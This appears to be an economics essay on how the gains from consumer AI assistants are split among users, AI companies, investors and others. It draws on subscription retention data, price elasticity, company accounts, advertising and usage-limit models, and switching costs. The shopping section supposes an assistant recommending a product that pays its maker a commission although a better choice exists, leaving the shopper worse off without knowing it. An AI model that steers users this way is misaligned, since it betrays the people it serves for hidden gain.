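Krugman's evidence is about jobs and interest rates. Companies are borrowing and spending enormous sums to build AI data centers, which helps push up the interest rates everyone pays. Yet employment in the official category that includes data centers has fallen since ChatGPT appeared. Building them creates few jobs for the money spent, because about two-thirds of the cost of a large AI site is computing equipment, most of it imported. Spending on nonresidential construction has hardly grown during the boom. Krugman concludes that hardly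 any of the benefits reach ordinary Americans.

Smith (2026), an economics blogger, replied to Krugman on October 5 in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*. He argues that Krugman should have looked at construction employment instead of construction spending. Employment in the industry has risen since late 2022, both in total and as a share of the workforce, even though the government was deporting construction workers. The gains were largest in the trades that data centers need, and construction workers' wages have grown faster than prices. Smith also says that Krugman basically ignored the boom's fiscal, macroeconomic and consumer benefits. He notes that Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine, and cites Dolfen and colleagues' estimate of the gains from online shopping as evidence of how wrong the prediction was.

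Neither side proves its case on jobs. The rise in construction employment since 2022 may not be due to AI, and flat construction spending could hide growth in data centers behind declines elsewhere. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), by President Obama's former chief economist, uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centers has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because so much of the equipment is imported. Adding the boom in share prices raises the effect to 0.6 percent and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. The extra demand also raises interest rates, which holds back housing. These estimates support both Krugman's claim that the direct effect of the spending is small and Smith's claim that it isn't zero. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff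 paper, also finds small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs so far.

The Stanford surveys support Smith on what users get from the product, but not by as much as the $183 billion suggests. More than 100 million Americans use AI and most would want some payment to stop, so it is wrong to say they get nothing. But the median value is $138 a year. If the boom raised the interest rate on a $300,000 mortgage by a tenth of a percentage point, the household would pay about $300 more in the first year, more than twice the median value. Savers would receive some of the extra interest, though households that rent or borrow might receive none.

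### What a chatbot survey leaves out

AI can also make households worse off whether or not they use it. *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households* (Bharwani, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, lists several ways this happens. Criminals use AI to clone voices and fake videos for scams. Data centers raise electricity bills, and companies use algorithms to set higher prices for travel and to make decisions about health insurance.

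Most of the totals in that report are not specific to AI. It cites an estimate that online scams and cybercrime cost Americans $148 billion in 2025, nearly as much as the estimated $183 billion surplus from AI, but fraud was growing long before generative AI. If AI accounted for a tenth of the losses, the cost would be about $15 billion, which is small beside the estimated surplus but roughly what the surplus would be if every user valued AI at the median. The report also gives $282 billion as the yearly economic cost of mental illness, but that total does not measure the effect of chatbots. It cites a study in which adults who used AI every day were 30 percent more likely to have at least moderate depression, though depressed people may turn to AI more often. The evidence is firmer for one cost. Carollo and colleagues find that demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips,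 which phones and home computers also need.

The surveys could not measure these harms because they asked people about losing their own access while everyone else kept theirs. A person who gives up ChatGPT for a month still gets the scam calls, pays the higher electricity bill, and could lose a job to AI. In March 2026, 20 percent of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that they would lose their job to AI or other automation within five years. Some of them may want $100 a month to give up AI and still prefer that nobody had it, as many college students feel about TikTok. For the same reason, the surveys miss benefits from other people's use, such as cheaper services or faster medical research, which reach even people who have never opened a chatbot.

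## Who keeps the gains from AI assistants: competition, prices and advertising

Surveys can estimate what an assistant is worth to its users, but the share of that value its maker can take depends on how easily users can leave. The best evidence comes from *Competition in Generative AI*, the study that found 2.9 percent of American consumers paying for a major AI service in April 2026. Egan and colleagues used 114 billion card transactions by 174 million people between January 2021 and April 2026 to see who paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, and for how long.

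OpenAI had by far the most subscribers, at 2.4 percent of consumers, while Anthropic had 0.5 percent. People earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those earning less than $50,000.

The records come from the payments company Fiserv. Two of the researchers sit unpaid on its advisory council, and one of them is also a paid consultant to the company. The main analysis uses only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which leaves 82 million people (Nordqvist, 2026, *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*). The data exclude free users and subscriptions that employers buy.

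### How long subscribers stay

Most people who start paying for an assistant stop within a year. The figures below are from a Harvard study, reported by Kitson (2026) in *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* and by IT之家 in *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026).

| Time since first payment | Still paying OpenAI | Still paying Anthropic | Still paying xAI |
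|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 77% | about 65% | about 65% |
| Three months | 65% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Six months | 55% | about 40% | about 40% |
| One year | about 45% | about 30% | about 33% |

Google kept between 20 and 25 percent after a year. Netflix and Spotify kept almost 70 percent.

Data from PNC Bank seem to conflict with the finding that retention is low. CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that about 2 percent of American households pay for generative AI, up roughly 155 percent in a year, and that PNC thinks subscriptions are "getting stickier". Both findings could be right. Retention can improve and still be low, and a household that switches from ChatGPT to Claude leaves OpenAI but still pays for AI.

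Perhaps few of the subscribers who leave switch to a rival. When OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of the other company's subscribers who switch to it rises by about 25 percent that month. If 2 in 100 normally switch, that means 2.5 in 100. Many of the others who leave probably go back to a free version, which would make free assistants the toughest competition for paid ones.

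### Loyalty to AI and loyalty to a company

Some people pay for both ChatGPT and Claude. They may like AI a lot, or each service may make the other more useful. In the second case, the companies have less reason to undercut each other's prices.

Egan and colleagues separate the two explanations with a model that the economist Matthew Gentzkow developed in 2007 to study print and online newspapers. In its simplest form, the value of having both services is

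v(both) = v(ChatGPT) + v(Claude) + Γ.

The services are complements if Γ is positive and substitutes if it is negative, in which case a person who has one gains less from adding the other. Because the data follow the same people over many months, the researchers can estimate Γ separately from a general liking for AI. If someone paid OpenAI in half of all months and Anthropic in half, and the two decisions were unrelated, they would pay both in a quarter of the months. More overlap than that suggests complements, and less suggests substitutes.

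The estimates show that people differ greatly in how much they value AI but little in which company they prefer. The correlation between people's taste for OpenAI's service and their taste for Anthropic's is 0.89, according to IT之家. The services have also become closer substitutes as their abilities have grown and converged, and fewer people now pay for more than one.

Suppose a subscriber values ChatGPT at $35 a month, Claude at $32 and the two together at $42. Claude adds only $7 of value for someone who already has ChatGPT, so at $20 each the subscriber buys ChatGPT alone. Although the subscriber values ChatGPT at $35, OpenAI can't charge more than $23, because above that price the subscriber would switch to Claude.

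### What the estimates imply for the split

The study estimates a price elasticity of about 4.6, so a provider that raised its price by 10 percent would lose close to half its subscribers. A company facing that elasticity earns the most when its margin over the cost of serving one more subscriber is 1/4.6, or 22 percent of the price. On a $20 plan, that margin is $4.35 a month, which also has to cover the cost of developing the model.

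The elasticity limits what the company earns but doesn't show how much users gain, because it presumably describes one provider raising its price while its rivals don't. At $20 a month, a subscriber who would give up AI altogether if the price reached $22 gains $2, or 31 percent of the combined gain to subscriber and company. One who would pay up to $60 gains $40, or 90 percent.

Egan and colleagues conclude that users will eventually get a large share of the gains unless models come to differ much more in quality. That condition matters because subscribers respond strongly to quality as well as price. Anthropic's paying customers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6 in February. When subscribers respond this quickly, a company that falls behind loses customers, but a company with a lasting lead could charge far more. Similarly, the price of Intel's best processor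 depended mainly on its lead over AMD's best one.

### Falling prices and open models

AI models have held their leads only briefly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies the market in which businesses connect their own software to a model and pay by the token, a fragment of a word. It uses data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models. The paper replaces a preliminary analysis that Fradkin published earlier in 2025, and some of the researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon.

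The top model on OpenRouter usually held its place for only a few months. The ten leading models in December 2025 together had 20 percent of the market in August, and none of them existed in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point during the year.

The price of using a model as capable as the best ones of 2023 fell about 1,000-fold in roughly two years. The price of computing on PCs took 27 years to fall 700-fold. But the average price businesses paid per token hardly changed, because they kept moving to better models. Smartphone buyers gained in much the same way, by getting better phones at similar prices.

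Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet they handled less than 30 percent of the tokens, and their share had been falling since August 2025. Many businesses therefore paid about ten times as much for something the tests don't measure, such as reliability. Anthropic's new Sonnet models took customers mainly from its older ones, which also suggests some loyalty.

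Differences in use may explain why households show weak loyalty despite these findings. Programmers wanted models close to the best available, while businesses used much less capable ones for translation and role play. Households mostly look things up and write, so a cheap model may soon be good enough for many of them.

AI prices for households have also started to fall. In June 2026 Google cut its cheapest AI plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, and Meta introduced its first paid AI plans, starting at $7.99. OpenAI was considering large price cuts, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026).

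### Revenue, computing and losses

Prices can be low because companies compete or because investors cover part of the cost. The accounts of the two largest independent AI companies show some of both.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result, third quarter | −$13.5 billion | −$0.6 billion |
| Promised spending on computing | $750 billion through 2030 | $895 billion |
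| Consumers' share of revenue, early 2026 | about 60% | about 20% |

Anthropic's revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on November 2 before selling shares to the public. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of that revenue came from selling tokens. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) notes that the company had gone back to making an operating loss.

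Anthropic went from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of computing that Anthropic bought on short contracts. Without that expense, Anthropic would have earned about $4.4 billion in the third quarter, or 26 percent of revenue. That figure overstates its underlying profit, because it needed at least some of the extra computing to serve its customers.

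OpenAI's position is weaker. According to 虎嗅网, it expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, 80 percent above its forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. Landymore reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November, 20 percent below its target, largely because customers were disappointed by GPT-6.2.

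### How much investors pay for users

If a billion people use ChatGPT, the $45 billion comes to $45 each. For comparison, the median American user gains $138 a year from all AI tools. But OpenAI spends much of the money on developing new models and on data centers for future use, so the subsidy for today's service could be much smaller, or zero if subscriptions and ads cover the cost of running existing models.

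The share of model development costs that counts as a subsidy to users depends on how long models last. A factory that runs for thirty years is an investment, and its early losses are a poor guide to later prices. If a model falls behind within months, its maker has to keep replacing it to hold on to customers, so development is closer to an ordinary running cost. In that case users are getting a large subsidy, and prices or usage limits will have to change when investors stop paying for it, as Uber's fares did.

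AI companies' spending on computing also transfers some of the gains to other producers. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments at $750 billion. That is about 15 years of its revenue at current rates, and Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of its revenue. In Teece's terms, computing is the scarce asset that every AI company needs. Chipmakers and cloud companies could therefore earn large profits even if AI companies earn none, as Intel and Microsoft did while PC makers competed their margins away.

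### What a $1.75 trillion valuation assumes

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The shares rose 17 percent on November 19, their first day of trading, which raised the company's value to about $1.75 trillion. These investors expect Anthropic to keep more than a tiny share of the gains.

The profit needed to justify the $1.75 trillion valuation depends on the return investors want. Suppose they want 10 percent a year, receive nothing for five years, and then receive profits that grow by 3 percent a year forever. The company must be worth $2.82 trillion after five years, and the first year's profit after that must be 7 percent of this value (the 10 percent return minus 3 percent growth), or $197 billion. Apple's operating profit in 2025 was $133 billion, before tax. If investors accept a return of 8 percent, the required profit falls to about $129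 billion.

The table shows how much value Anthropic's products would have to create each year for it to earn $197 billion.

| Share Anthropic keeps | Value its products must create each year | Compared with world output today |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $9.9 trillion | about 8% |
| 10% | $2.0 trillion | about 1.6% |
| 30% | $0.7 trillion | about 0.5% |

The valuation is therefore compatible with users and other businesses keeping most of the gains, but only if those gains are enormous. Even if they are right, the Stanford estimates of $172 billion and $183 billion for American users are far below the total gains in any row of the table, though they leave out most of what AI is worth to businesses and everything outside the United States.

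Nordhaus's 2 percent is probably too low for a single company, since Mansfield's studies imply that companies often keep a quarter to a half of what their own products are worth. But Nordhaus's calculation about the dot-com companies suggests that investors can overestimate this share for a whole industry. Anthropic's share price also moves quickly, and within about two weeks it fell below the price at which the company sold the shares and then rose to 45 percent above it.

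The valuation also gives little direct evidence about households, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Those businesses may keep what they save or pass it on to their customers, as the firms in Hitt and Brynjolfsson's study apparently did with their savings from computers.

### Advertising in assistants

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Users could avoid them by paying for a Plus or Pro plan, or by accepting fewer free messages a day. Ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August and $3 billion by early December, or about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that the company cited advertising when asked about its slowing growth.

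Advertising could grow much larger. Facebook earned $227 from each user in the United States and Canada in 2023. If OpenAI earned as much from each of the roughly 93 million Americans who used ChatGPT in March 2026, it would take in about $21 billion a year from them.

Past experience suggests that users can keep most of the gains from a service funded by ads. Broadcasters kept about 3 percent of the combined gain from free television by Noll's estimate, and ads reduced Facebook's value to its typical user by less than a tenth. An assistant's ads could do more harm because people rely on its advice. A television commercial doesn't change the program, but a sponsor could influence which laptop an assistant recommends. OpenAI says that ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers, but ads may still make users trust the answers less or tell the assistant less about themselves. *Monetizing Intelligence*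 (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27 percent said that ads would make them less willing to let an assistant personalize its answers.

Ji and colleagues model a monopolist that offers a menu of plans that differ in quality, amount of advertising and price. Users differ in how much they value quality, measured by θ on a scale from 0 to 1. The company can't see any individual's θ, so it has to design plans that people will choose for themselves.

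This creates a problem at the bottom of the menu. If the company improves a cheap plan, it can charge that plan's users more, but subscribers to better plans become more tempted to move down, so it has to cut their prices. When values of θ are spread evenly, giving one more unit of quality to a user of type θ brings in

θ − (1 − θ) = 2θ − 1,

before the cost of computing. The result is negative for everyone below 0.5, so a company that relies only on subscriptions gives those people nothing, even though they would find the service useful.

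Now suppose ads spoil a fifth of a plan's quality but earn the company 0.2 for each unit of quality it supplies, because better answers attract more valuable ads. The return becomes 0.8 × (2θ − 1) + 0.2, which is positive for everyone with θ above 0.375. People between 0.375 and 0.5 therefore gain a service that the ads pay for.

Other users lose in the full model. Advertising worsens the mid-tier plans, which carry some ads. Subscribers to the best plan then have a less attractive alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same ad-free service.

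A limit on ads can help or hurt users. A moderate limit makes the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the company to lower the price of the better ones. A complete ban removes the ad revenue that paid for service to users on the cheapest plans. Ji and colleagues find cases in which users as a group do best under a moderate limit. They also find that cheaper computing can lead the company to show fewer ads while earning more from them, because each ad appears beside a better answer.

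The model leaves out competitors and is not fitted to data, so it shows what is possible rather than what will happen. Where users can easily change provider, a rival with fewer ads would limit how far the company could go with advertising. That protection is weaker if every free assistant carries ads, as every commercial television network did.

### Paid plans and usage limits

Companies can seldom set a separate price for each customer, but they can come closer to this by selling several versions of a product, because customers reveal how much they value it by the version they choose. AI companies do this by reserving their best models or longer use for subscribers.

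Limits on cheaper plans also affect people on the top plan, because they let the company charge more for it. Suppose an assistant has 70 casual users and 30 heavy users, and the heavy users value the top plan at $100 a month. A generous cheap plan is worth $10 to casual users and $60 to heavy ones. If the company charges $10 for it, heavy users would gain $50 by choosing it, so the company can't charge more than $50 for the top plan. Strict limits lower the cheap plan's value to $8 for casual users and $20 for heavy ones. The company can then charge $8 for the cheap plan and up to $88 for the top plan.

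| | Generous cheap plan | Cheap plan with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the cheap plan | $10 | $8 |
| Price of the top plan | $50 | $88 |
| Company's revenue | $2,200 | $3,200 |
| Users' gain | $1,500 | $360 |

The limits barely affect casual users but let the company raise the price of the top plan by $38 without improving it. A rival that sold an equally good top plan for $50 would undo the increase.

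Nearly all subscribers so far pay $30 a month or less, so few households pay the high prices in this example. Companies also have an ordinary reason to limit use, because each answer costs them money, while an extra television viewer cost a broadcaster nothing. Yumei Dou of the investment research firm InAI Capital says competition holds down subscription prices while "usage per customer is surging" (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*).

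Intel's processors are the closest historical parallel. Buyers of the newest chips paid the most, and ordinary households got the same chips later for much less. The wait may be shorter in AI because the cost of a given level of ability has fallen faster, but free users will stay behind if companies keep improving the models they reserve for subscribers.

### Personal history as a switching cost

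An assistant that knows a user's work, family and past conversations is harder to replace. In early 2026 Google began connecting Gemini to people's Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history, a level of access that a new company can't easily match. Users who switch may have to move their saved conversations and files, or give the new assistant the same background again.

The effort of switching assistants lets a company charge more than its rivals, but only up to a limit. If a user values that effort at $60 and expects to stay with a new assistant for a year, their current provider can charge up to $5 a month more than an equally good rival. If they expect to stay for three years, the limit is $1.67 a month. A company could also take the extra money through ads or lower quality.

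Retention rates of 20 to 45 percent suggest that this cost is still small. Google had the lowest rate of the four companies, but the card records end in April 2026, only a few months after it began connecting Gemini to its other services. PNC found that subscribers are becoming more likely to stay, which could be an early sign of lock-in or of better assistants.

If switching assistants becomes harder, the companies that make them could earn profits like Apple's, whose operating profit has been at least 24 percent of revenue every year since 2010. An assistant's memory is easier to move than an iPhone owner's apps, because much of it is text that another assistant can read. European data protection law already gives people the right to move personal data they have provided from one company to another. That right doesn't clearly cover what an assistant has inferred about them, which may be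 the most useful part of its memory.

### Assistants that shop for the user

Companies can also earn money from what users buy through their assistants. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting Americans use ChatGPT to buy from sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, and the sellers paid a fee on each purchase. OpenAI said the fee would not affect which products ChatGPT recommended.

Fees from sellers give an assistant's maker a reason to recommend products that suit the user less well. Suppose one pair of headphones would leave a shopper $30 better off and its seller pays no commission, while another would leave the shopper $22 better off and its seller pays $10. If the assistant recommends the second pair, its maker earns $10 and the shopper ends up $8 worse off than with the first, probably without knowing it. Competition protects users less from this than from high prices, because people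 won't switch assistants over a loss they don't notice.

Fees on sellers can also raise prices. Dolfen and colleagues' estimates imply that shoppers gained about 14 cents for each dollar they spent online. If assistants charged sellers a 5 percent fee and sellers passed it all on, shoppers would lose more than a third of that gain on those purchases. Amazon did something similar when it expanded its advertising business.

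But an assistant could also weaken Amazon's position. It can check dozens of shops in seconds and read past the first pages of results, which makes it harder for any shop to hide a cheaper offer. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop its shopping assistant from buying on Amazon's site, partly on the grounds that the assistant did not identify itself. Whether shoppers or sellers gain more from these assistants will depend on who pays for them and whether shops have to allow them.

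### Consolidation after a bust

OpenAI's difficulty in raising money makes it plausible that some AI companies will fail or merge. It cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6.

Use is already concentrated in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose combined share rose from around 85 percent in 2025 to about 91 percent in 2026, according to Fideres' *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*. The consultancy argues that most dominant platforms began in competitive markets that later shrank to one or two companies, and expects Doctorow's cycle of falling quality to follow. It cites a 2024 prediction by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra that generative AI will take the same path.

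Losing rivals would raise prices because subscribers would have fewer alternatives. With an elasticity of 4.6, a $20 plan implies a cost of about $15.65 per subscriber. If the elasticity fell to 2 after several rivals closed, the most profitable price would be twice the cost, or about $31. Free users would more likely see additional ads and stricter limits.

Three strong competitors may still be enough to protect users. In Goettler and Gordon's model, customers got 88 percent of the gains from PC processors, even though two companies made nearly all of them. But AI subscribers are more like Rwanda's phone users, who got only half of the gains under a near-monopoly.

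Companies that survive a shakeout do not always take back buyers' earlier gains. The surviving American carmakers did not, but the container shipping lines formed cartels, and Amazon's profit per dollar of sales rose years after the dot-com crash.

Open models make it harder for companies that survive an AI bust to raise prices, because people can keep using a model they have downloaded even if its maker closes. The number of companies that run models for customers, mostly open ones, rose from 27 to 90 during 2025, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same models. This competition would keep today's abilities cheap, but it would not bring in the money to train better models. If investors stopped funding new open models, the remaining companies could charge more for abilities that only their latest models have.
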